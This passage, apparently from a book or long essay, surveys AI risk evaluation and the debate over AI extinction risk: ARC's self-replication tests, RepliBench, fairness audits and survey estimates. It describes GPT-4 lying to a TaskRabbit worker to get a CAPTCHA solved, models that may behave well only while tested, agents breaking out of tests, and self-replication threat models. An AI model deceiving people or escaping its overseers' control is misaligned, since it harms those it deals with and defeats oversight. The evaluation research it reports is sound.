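*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), also published in May 2023, set out a plan that tied such work together. It proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, separately, whether it is inclined to use them harmfully. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes. They listed nine capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", and proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm were it misused or misaligned.

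The paper defines "extreme" harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable political disruption such as a war between states. This is far below Bostrom's threshold for an existential risk, so a reader can accept the whole proposal while rejecting longtermism. The paper cites Carlsmith's and Turner's work on power-seeking, but it also bases its case for testing on terrorism and cybercrime, and concern about those does not require a philosophy of the far future.

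Developers turned the plan into company policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These frameworks name capabilities that would require stronger safeguards and describe how the company will test for them. ARC's evaluation team promoted the idea as a promising way to reduce catastrophic risks. By February 2025, METR's list of such policies covered eight companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Each framework is a promise whose terms the company sets and can change.

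Governments set up their own testing bodies. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its founding plan listed four evaluation priorities: capabilities that people could misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems and loss of control. The United States created a counterpart, and according to Transformer, Christiano became its head of safety. In November 2024, the two bodies published a joint test of an Anthropic model that covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

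### From a threat model to a safeguard

ARC's team gave the fullest early account of the method in a pilot study of self-replication, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The study began with a threat model in which an AI system spreads to computers that nobody supervises and earns money to run more copies of itself. Anyone assessing a system with this ability has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over several years. At that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage.

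The next step is to work out which capabilities the scenario requires. Kinniment and colleagues named four that a model would need: making money, using it to get computing power, installing and improving itself on new machines, and noticing when a strategy fails so that it can try another. They deliberately left out the ability to escape a developer's control, because the evaluation was also supposed to estimate the maximum danger if thieves stole and spread the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned).

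They then chose 12 tasks, each meant to be easier than replicating in the real world. The simplest was to search a computer's files for a password. A harder one was to set up an open-source model on a rented server. One of the hardest was to obtain a student's university login by phishing. The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails and simulated the replies.

Four agents, built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, attempted each task once, for a total of 48 runs. A person marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The agents finished only the easiest tasks. In one phishing run, an agent took more than a hundred actions and drafted a plausible email, but it had researched a different person with the same name as the target.

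The overseers overrode refusals because the study measured ability. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, they replaced that sentence with one announcing a plan. They did this ten times in the phishing run, in about 6% of the agent's actions. A criminal with a stolen model could train the refusals away, so counting them as failures would have understated the danger. Because refusals were overridden, the results do not show how an ordinary user's chatbot would behave.

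An agent that fails these easier tasks is unlikely to manage the whole chain, so failure is reassuring. Success is harder to interpret because the real task contains obstacles that the test left out. Kinniment and colleagues judged their agents far from able to replicate, but warned that the study gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless someone also tested those during training. Further training or better supporting software could also make an existing model more capable.

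In the remaining steps, the developer decides in advance what result will count as a warning and how it will respond: tighten security around the weights, monitor the model's use, restrict access or delay the release. The warning threshold has to lie below the level at which the harm becomes possible, since a later improvement may close the gap before the next test. No experiment determines the size of that gap, which depends on how much risk and delay the developer will accept.

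### Reading a success rate

The number of trials limits what these evaluations can show. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model succeeded in none of 100 trials on replication tasks, though it completed some of the substeps. The model also failed all ten trials on machine-learning tasks from METR. If the trials were independent and equally likely to succeed, zero successes in 100 would rule out, at 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 3%. Zero in ten would rule out only rates above about 26%.

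In the same document, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 95% on the coding questions from its research interviews. That score is "pass@100", the share of questions on which at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. A model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt would score about 95%, because 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The danger from such a model depends on whether an attacker can try 100 times and recognise an attempt that worked.

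Scores on self-replication tasks have since risen steeply. The UK institute's benchmark, RepliBench, divides replication into components such as passing identity checks, acquiring computing power and launching successor agents. The *RepliBench* page on TakeOverBench, an independent tracking site, lists 86 tasks in 20 families and a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. In December 2025 the institute reported that success on component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

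The two findings are compatible. Suppose replication requires several steps in a row, and a model has a 60% chance at each. The chance of completing the whole chain depends heavily on the number of steps and on how often the model can retry:

| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing 5 steps | Chance of passing 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
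| 2 | 84% | 42% | 17% |
| 3 | 94% | 72% | 52% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

These invented numbers assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. A model that misunderstands a step will probably misunderstand it again, and a failed attempt may alert a bank or a server company. An average can also hide a step that the model never passes. A model that passes four steps 75% of the time and never passes a fifth averages 60%, but it never completes the chain. The institute's judgement therefore depends on knowing about particular obstacles, which the headline figure does not include. The table also shows how quickly that judgement could become outdated if models learned to recover from their mistakes.

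### Audits and model cards

Model evaluation also grew out of research on present harms, some of which predates ARC's test. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by gender and skin tone. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, a difference that a single accuracy figure for each product would not have shown.

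Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in 2019. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions, which had error rates 18 to 30 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that naming the companies publicly helped, though Amazon may have differed from them in many other ways.

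In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Raji and Gebru, proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, stating its intended uses and breaking down its test results by groups of people and conditions of use. In 2020, Raji and others extended auditing to the inside of companies, with checks at each stage of a product's development. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2023 that testing a generative model in isolation is not enough. Their "sociotechnical" evaluation has three layers: what the system can do, how it affects people when they use it, and how it affects society once it is widely used. On this view, the harm from a model's bad medical advice depends on who asks, whether they believe it and whether they can see a doctor.

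The two traditions meet in the system card. OpenAI named model cards as an inspiration in a footnote to the GPT-4 card, which also reports ARC's replication test. The first prominent test for power-seeking therefore appeared in a format that fairness researchers had devised. Shevlane and colleagues also presented their proposal as an extension of the existing "toolbox" of evaluations for gender and racial bias, toxicity and truthfulness. They hoped that alignment research could develop as fairness research had, with early findings of bias stimulating a new field.

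Iason Gabriel and Will Hawkins of Google DeepMind co-wrote both the extreme-risks paper and an influential 2021 survey, led by Weidinger, of language models' ethical and social harms. In comments to NIST, the American standards agency, Apollo Research cited Raji's work on audits alongside Shevlane's and Kinniment's work as rival interpretations of the same practices.

The methods still differ for good reasons. A bias audit compares groups, so it needs representative cases and the product as people use it. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures the most a model can be made to do, so its designers remove refusals and supply helpful tools. Access also differs. Buolamwini and Gebru could test products already on sale and publish the results without permission, whereas ARC needed OpenAI's consent to examine an unreleased model.

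Shevlane and colleagues also made two exclusions that matter to critics. They left out "structural" risks, which depend mainly on social and economic forces, and the risk that a model does an important job incompetently. They argued that existing tests of accuracy were better suited to detecting incompetence. Dividing the work this way is defensible if somebody funds both parts, but the paper doesn't propose that, and its recommendations to companies and governments concern only extreme risks.

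### How a system card divides its space

One way to compare the two concerns is to count how many of the twelve risk areas listed in the GPT-4 card fall under each. Each area counts once, under the harm it mainly concerns, regardless of how long its discussion is.

Three entries concern capabilities that could enable catastrophe: weapons, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors", the heading that covers ARC's test. Six concern harms that earlier language models already risked causing: false statements, harmful content, bias and unequal service, disinformation, invasion of privacy, and overreliance by users. Interactions with other systems, economic impacts and the acceleration of AI development fit neither group. Cybersecurity could also count as a present harm, because GPT-4 could already help write phishing emails, and the split would then be two to seven. Child safety and users' wellbeing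 have no entries of their own, though advice on self-harm falls under harmful content.

Half the entries on the card's list concern present harms, but the number of entries is a poor guide to the quality of the tests. OpenAI measured harmful language with automated tests and reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, against 6.48% for its predecessor. For autonomous replication, it gave only ARC's conclusion and a few examples. On bias, OpenAI focused on stereotypes and demeaning statements. It did little testing of "allocative" harms, such as the unfair distribution of jobs or loans, and relied partly on rules that barred customers from certain high-risk uses. A reader worried about discrimination in hiring would therefore learn little from the card.

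The list dates from March 2023, before any of the safety frameworks. Those frameworks commit companies to testing for severe risks, so one early card is not enough to establish the proportions in later ones.

### Do the tests measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, questions benchmarks that developers use to claim progress on safety. Several of the researchers were at the Center for AI Safety, which itself warns that AI could cause human extinction. The team combined many models' results on ordinary capability tests into one general score and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher safety score as the result of safety work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cite this criticism to support a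 broader complaint that safety researchers substitute benchmarks for judgements about values.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was one of the benchmarks whose scores tracked general capability. In 2023 OpenAI credited its measures against made-up facts with raising GPT-4's accuracy on it to about 60%, from about 30% for an earlier version. Readers cannot tell how much of that gain came from those measures without knowing how much the two versions differed in general ability.

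The criticism has less force against dangerous-capability evaluations. A high score there is a warning, and skill at cyberattacks should rise with skill at programming. A close correlation would instead raise doubts about whether the special tests add anything to ordinary ones. GPT-4o's results suggest that they do, since the model did well on interview questions but failed entirely at replication. For some present harms, the correlation may be welcome. A model that makes fewer factual errors misleads fewer people, whatever caused the improvement, though its developer should not credit the gain to safety research.

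*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK institute, compare this research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace, who led one such project, concluded from film of his chimpanzee, Nim, that it had largely been imitating its trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming similarly read human motives into behaviour, rely on anecdotes and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that most of the papers come from a small, tight-knit group that already expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink.

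In the best-known anecdote from the GPT-4 test, the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had prompted it to reason in writing, and it had written that it should not reveal what it was. The test showed that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but not how often it would lie or whether it would do so outside a set-up that rewarded lying. OpenAI warned that the card's examples were "cherry picked" and that a single example could not show the variety of ways a problem might appear.

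Evaluators can reply that most dangerous-capability tests are not meant to measure a model's motives. When Kinniment and colleagues overrode a model's refusals, they openly set aside the question of what it would do without that intervention. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions and more cautious language because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

Better controls would also expose weak evidence of safety. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down may not match what it does when it has a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown. A model that can recognise tests might behave well only during them. Researchers have since gained examples of unstaged behaviour from accidents in which agents broke out of their tests. In July 2026, METR set out what outside investigators would need to see to establish why an agent had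 acted as it did.

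## Whether the case rests on very small probabilities

Critics often say that the focus on extinction rests on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives. Some defenders do argue this way, but others claim that AI has something like a one-in-ten chance of ending or permanently crippling humanity, which would be alarming even without counting future lives. Critics often merge these arguments, although an objection that defeats one may not affect the other.

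### Bostrom's arithmetic

The best-known calculation of the tiny-probability kind comes from the article on existential risk that Bostrom published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes ten million successive populations of a billion, or 10¹⁶ lives. He then considered an action that cuts existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸:

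10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

On Bostrom's estimates, an almost imperceptible reduction in risk is worth 100 million expected lives. He calls these estimates conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run as software. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes the passage.

Bostrom estimates 10⁵² future lives if software minds are included. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and assumes that risk falls by only a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He says this reduction is still worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, and a reader who could not reproduce his result wrote the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*. The error does not affect the argument because the argument works with almost any numbers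 of this size, which troubles its critics.

The tiny number in both calculations is the reduction in risk rather than the risk itself. Bostrom's arithmetic gives the same result whether the initial chance of catastrophe is 50% or 0.5%, so it does not depend on extinction being unlikely.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Yudkowsky named the standard objection "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom himself later wrote it up as a dialogue. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds $100, and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. Pascal thinks the chance that the stranger will pay is one in 10¹⁵. If the stranger promises $10¹⁸, the expected payment is $1,000, so someone who maximises expected value should hand over the wallet. Pascal can assign lower probabilities to larger promises, but unless the probability falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows, the stranger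 can still get the wallet by promising more.

Philosophers call the general view behind this "fanaticism". It holds that for any good outcome you could have for certain, a tiny chance of some sufficiently better outcome is preferable. Most people find that absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to avoid. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives seems better than saving 1,000 for certain. If you multiply the chance by 0.99 again and the number of lives by ten, the new gamble seems better still. After about 2,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is roughly two in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either reject one of the small steps or deny that "better than" carries over from step to step.

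The simplest response is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the chance of dying on a short car journey is below one in a million, and a person who ignored it on every journey would never wear a seat belt. Neither side has a rule that handles all of these cases well. It is reasonable to conclude that expected value becomes a bad guide when probabilities are small enough, even without knowing exactly where that happens, and Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ is extremely small.

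### Thorstad's objections to the numbers

Thorstad accepts the method for the sake of argument and looks for mistakes that have inflated the results, one of which concerns time. Humanity reaches Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives only if it survives for a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the level of risk is constant, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long requires the risk to stay below about two in a million per century. Even a reduction of "one millionth of one percentage point" therefore requires an extraordinarily safe future if it applies to the whole billion years.

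An action that makes only the present century safer is worth much less, because a later catastrophe can still destroy what it saved. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and every century humanity survives is equally valuable. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries in total, including this one (1 ÷ 0.2). Eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of getting those five by 20 percentage points, so it is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 century. If the risk were only 1% per century, survival would bring an expected 100 centuries, but eliminating this century's risk would raise the chance of getting them by just one percentage point, so it would still be worth one century.

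A summary of the argument on the Oxford Uehiro Centre blog gives the formula for a more generous model. In that model, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv/r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century. The result is the same as for a future in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

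| Risk in every century | Value of removing all of this century's risk, if centuries are equal | The same, if centuries steadily improve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 century | 5 centuries |
| 1% | 1 century | 100 centuries |
| 0.01% | 1 century | 10,000 centuries |

In the last column, a person who thinks the risk is 100 times higher should value reducing it 100 times less. That is awkward for longtermists, who tend to think both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

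They usually reply that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, surviving this century would bring an average of about 1,000 more. If those centuries are equally valuable, removing this century's risk is worth 200 of them. This reply is coherent, but it needs a reason to expect the risk to fall that far and stay that low for so long. Some people hope that well-aligned AI will provide the protection, which adds another speculative step.

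Thorstad's models seriously weaken the claim that reducing existential risk matters more than everything else. They have much less effect on the claim that it matters a great deal, because even the lowest value in the table is a century of human life.

### What AI researchers estimate

The philosopher Huw Price replies differently in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), saying that the mugging objection hardly applies to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a standard example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. These figures were Ord's own judgements, and he did not derive them from a model.

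Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has collected estimates from a much wider circle, surveying people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The group ran a fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

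For the main question, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion, because people answer such questions in round numbers and a modest shift can move the median from one popular answer to the next. The mean rose by only about two points.

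An average also hides how much researchers disagree. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The wording of the questions changes the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The median answer was 5% when the question covered catastrophes from any cause, but 10% when it covered only those caused by a human inability to control AI, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but random groups should not differ in that direction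 if their members are reasoning carefully about probability.

The gap is even larger for questions about dates. The 2024 respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but for the automation of every occupation the date was 2098. The gap was wider still in 2023, at more than 69 years according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The respondents know how AI systems work, but they evidently do not have a settled forecast for a survey to record.

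The low response rate raises the possibility that worried researchers were more willing to reply. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, estimated the potential effect in a comment on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If people concerned about the risk were three times as likely to answer, the share giving it at least a 10% chance would fall from the reported 40% to about 20%. The same correction would lower the 51% in the newest round to about 26%, so even a heavy bias would leave about a quarter of these researchers at or above 10%. For those who think lab employees know best, the sample might also err the other way, because staff at the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues and are probably underrepresented.

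A self-selected audience is a much worse sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people surveyed at Harvard, who had come to hear about the subject, gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event started.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about a more definite outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These figures are compatible with the AI Impacts results, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future without mass death.

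A researcher can give a high estimate of the risk of extinction and, without contradiction, worry more about other harms. In the 2024 survey, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% said this about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions an open-ended question put to more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom just 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

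Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was also 10%, and their answers varied far less than people's. This adds no independent evidence for the figure. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including reports of the surveys.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

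These numbers reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

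Other prominent researchers followed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. Christiano gave no figure, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams assumed that nobody would regulate AI or coordinate a slowdown.

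The press tended to treat all this as one claim. The Los Angeles Times' own summary attached Hubinger's figure to "this decade", which moved his deadline from about 2036 to about 2030. In fact the estimates differ in what they predict and by when:

| Estimate from | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | A century | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 respondents | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 10% |
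| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Hubinger | Extinction from AI | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |

Although both use the number ten, Hubinger's claim is far stronger than the survey median because he leaves out disempowerment and allows only a decade. The institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% even with rapid progress, and at 5% by 2050.

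Statements by laboratory staff also come from a selected group. After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading laboratories, several of whom spoke openly of extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative. Palisade had approached people through its own contacts, and safety teams were overrepresented. Ball complained in Prospect that journalists had barely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and had assumed that those who make the technology must know best. His complaint is fair, because building a language model teaches a person how it behaves but gives no practice in forecasting human extinction.

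### Counting only people now alive

About 8 billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.001). Thorstad's objections about distant centuries don't apply to this calculation, because it counts only people who already exist.

Everything now depends on the 0.1. Suppose that a research programme costs $1 billion:

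| Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved among people now alive | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $125 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | $12.5 million |

In the first row, the programme would be one of the most cost-effective in the history of philanthropy. In the second, the money would probably save more lives if spent on malaria nets. The third uses the reduction from Bostrom's calculation, which is worth 80 lives if only the present generation counts, compared with the 100 million he got by including future generations.

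Nobody has measured which row is right, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because extinction happens at most once and researchers cannot compare worlds with and without the programme. They can measure whether a technique makes a model more obedient, but not how much that changes humanity's chance of survival. The technique might even lower that chance. Christiano's method of learning from human preferences, for instance, helped turn language models into popular products, which may have sped up the race that many alignment researchers fear.

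Estimates of total risk have some bearing on this. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk, which is at least conceivable for a large programme, but it would have to eliminate a 0.1% risk completely. A high risk does not guarantee a large reduction, however, since someone who believes extinction is nearly certain may expect another billion dollars to achieve nothing.

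Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply similar reasoning to public spending in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They also think democratic governments should not adopt the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by living citizens for the sake of future ones.

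A rough calculation for the United States shows why the sums become large. Suppose the government values preventing one death at $10 million and counts only its own 340 million residents. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points saves 340,000 expected lives, worth $3.4 trillion. If the reduction is a thousand times smaller, the figure is $3.4 billion. Either figure would justify some spending, but the smaller one would not justify much, and choosing between them again means guessing the size of the reduction.

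### Whether the estimates are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such guesses. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers how a forecaster could justify a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which looks more scientific than it is when they express it as a percentage.

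A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is only limited evidence that their very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose that somebody says 1% whenever the true probability is 0.1%. Over 100 such forecasts, there would probably be no events, but that would also happen quite often if 1% were correct. It would take several hundred forecasts to expose the error. Kauk notes that specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) have differed on AI risk by roughly a factor of ten. We cannot tell from their records which group is right.

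The technology newsletter Big Technology took the same position during the September controversy, calling the risk "completely unquantifiable". In November 2026, two writers in the Breakthrough Journal argued that extinction is the wrong standard and that policy should address plausible catastrophes instead. Both had spent years criticising apocalyptic claims in environmental politics, and they were sceptical of talk about "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They cited a 2025 RAND Corporation study that, by their account, ruled out extinction through an AI-triggered nuclear war only because too few usable warheads exist to kill everyone. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not have counted as extinction.

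This is a good reason to ask about catastrophe instead of extinction, but it does not show that the danger is improbable. Catastrophe includes extinction, so it must be at least as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

Price answers the more general complaint about unreliable numbers by arguing that risk managers regularly work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at nearer one in 100. There had been too few launches to settle the matter statistically, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

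Doing nothing also rests on an assumption about the size of the risk. On the same American figures, a $1 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would pay for itself if the risk were above about three in a million. A government that rejects the programme because the risk is unproven is therefore acting as if the risk were smaller than that, and it has no better evidence for this number than Hubinger has for his. The government could more strongly object that the programme might not remove a tenth of the risk. It could also point out that spending $1 billion on research differs from banning the training of new models, which would place a large burden on people who reject the estimate behind the ban.

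Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could destroy the species. Nobody can demonstrate that an unfamiliar technology is that safe, so this standard could forbid almost any technology about which someone can tell a frightening enough story. Price relies on expert opinion to filter out the fanciful stories, but experts disagree about AI.

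The unreliability objection is therefore right about precision. A 10% estimate should not go into a cost-benefit calculation as though somebody had measured it, and a policy that makes sense at 10% but not at 2% has very weak support. But the objection does not support a low estimate. Critics sometimes move from "we cannot estimate this" to "this is very unlikely" without noticing that these are different claims.

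"Low-probability" is mostly wrong as a description of what the field claims. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many leading researchers and executives signed in 2023, gives no probability and does not mention future generations. Most people in the field who do give a number say 1% or more, and a 1% chance of killing everyone would be intolerable in any other industry. The label fits Bostrom's calculations better, and it fits the difference that one donor or researcher can expect to make, which is tiny on almost any estimate. Critics may still be right that the true risk is tiny, but that is their own estimate and they need to argue for it, as Thorstad tries to do by attacking the claim that capable agents will seek power.

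## The crowding-out argument, premise by premise

Crawford and Calo argued in *Nature* in October 2016 that fear of future machines distracts people from the effects of existing ones, a complaint that chatbots later made famous. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI. They wrote that hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI systems, but researchers had no agreed way to assess the lasting effects on people.

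One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It mostly worked well, but it advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the program's training records as cases that needed further care. Understanding the error meant studying the hospital's rules as well as its software. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for much more of this "social-systems analysis". They complained that public debate had been dominated instead by hypothetical cases, both the trolley problem for self-driving cars and the machine that takes over the world.

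Crawford and Calo's examples are good evidence that researchers had neglected this work, but weaker evidence that fear of superintelligence was the reason. They themselves observed that many researchers who rejected the idea of a runaway machine intelligence still supported putting largely untested systems into social institutions. Fear of superintelligence can't explain why those researchers overlooked present harms.

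### The quarrel of 2023

When the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson began a year of safety work at OpenAI in 2022, he had only recently learned that AI ethics and AI safety were different things. He said the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) considers this quip exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

The hostility became public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called for a six-month halt in training. The letter cited the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors on that paper replied within days in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as systems for telling synthetic media from real, but objected that it addressed none of the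 harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism for the omission. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and more than 350 others signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Its organisers thought that the most severe risks were being neglected, rather than present harms. They wrote in the preamble that people were already discussing many urgent risks from AI but could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe ones.

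*Nature* sided with the critics in a June editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors, whom Price quotes, compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and argued that such warnings encourage investment and weaken the case for regulation. That August, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, another "Stochastic Parrots" author, made a similar case in *Scientific American* and urged policymakers to focus on harms such as wrongful arrests and surveillance.

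### Four versions of the charge

These critics were making several claims, and each needs different evidence. Some were talking about attention. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes how bias, misinformation and threats to privacy come to seem trivial beside human annihilation. This could happen in a reader's mind, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, or in a newsroom, where an extinction story takes the space of a story about welfare algorithms. Either could happen without the other. If stories compete for space, coverage of present harms will fall below its usual level in weeks when extinction is in the news.

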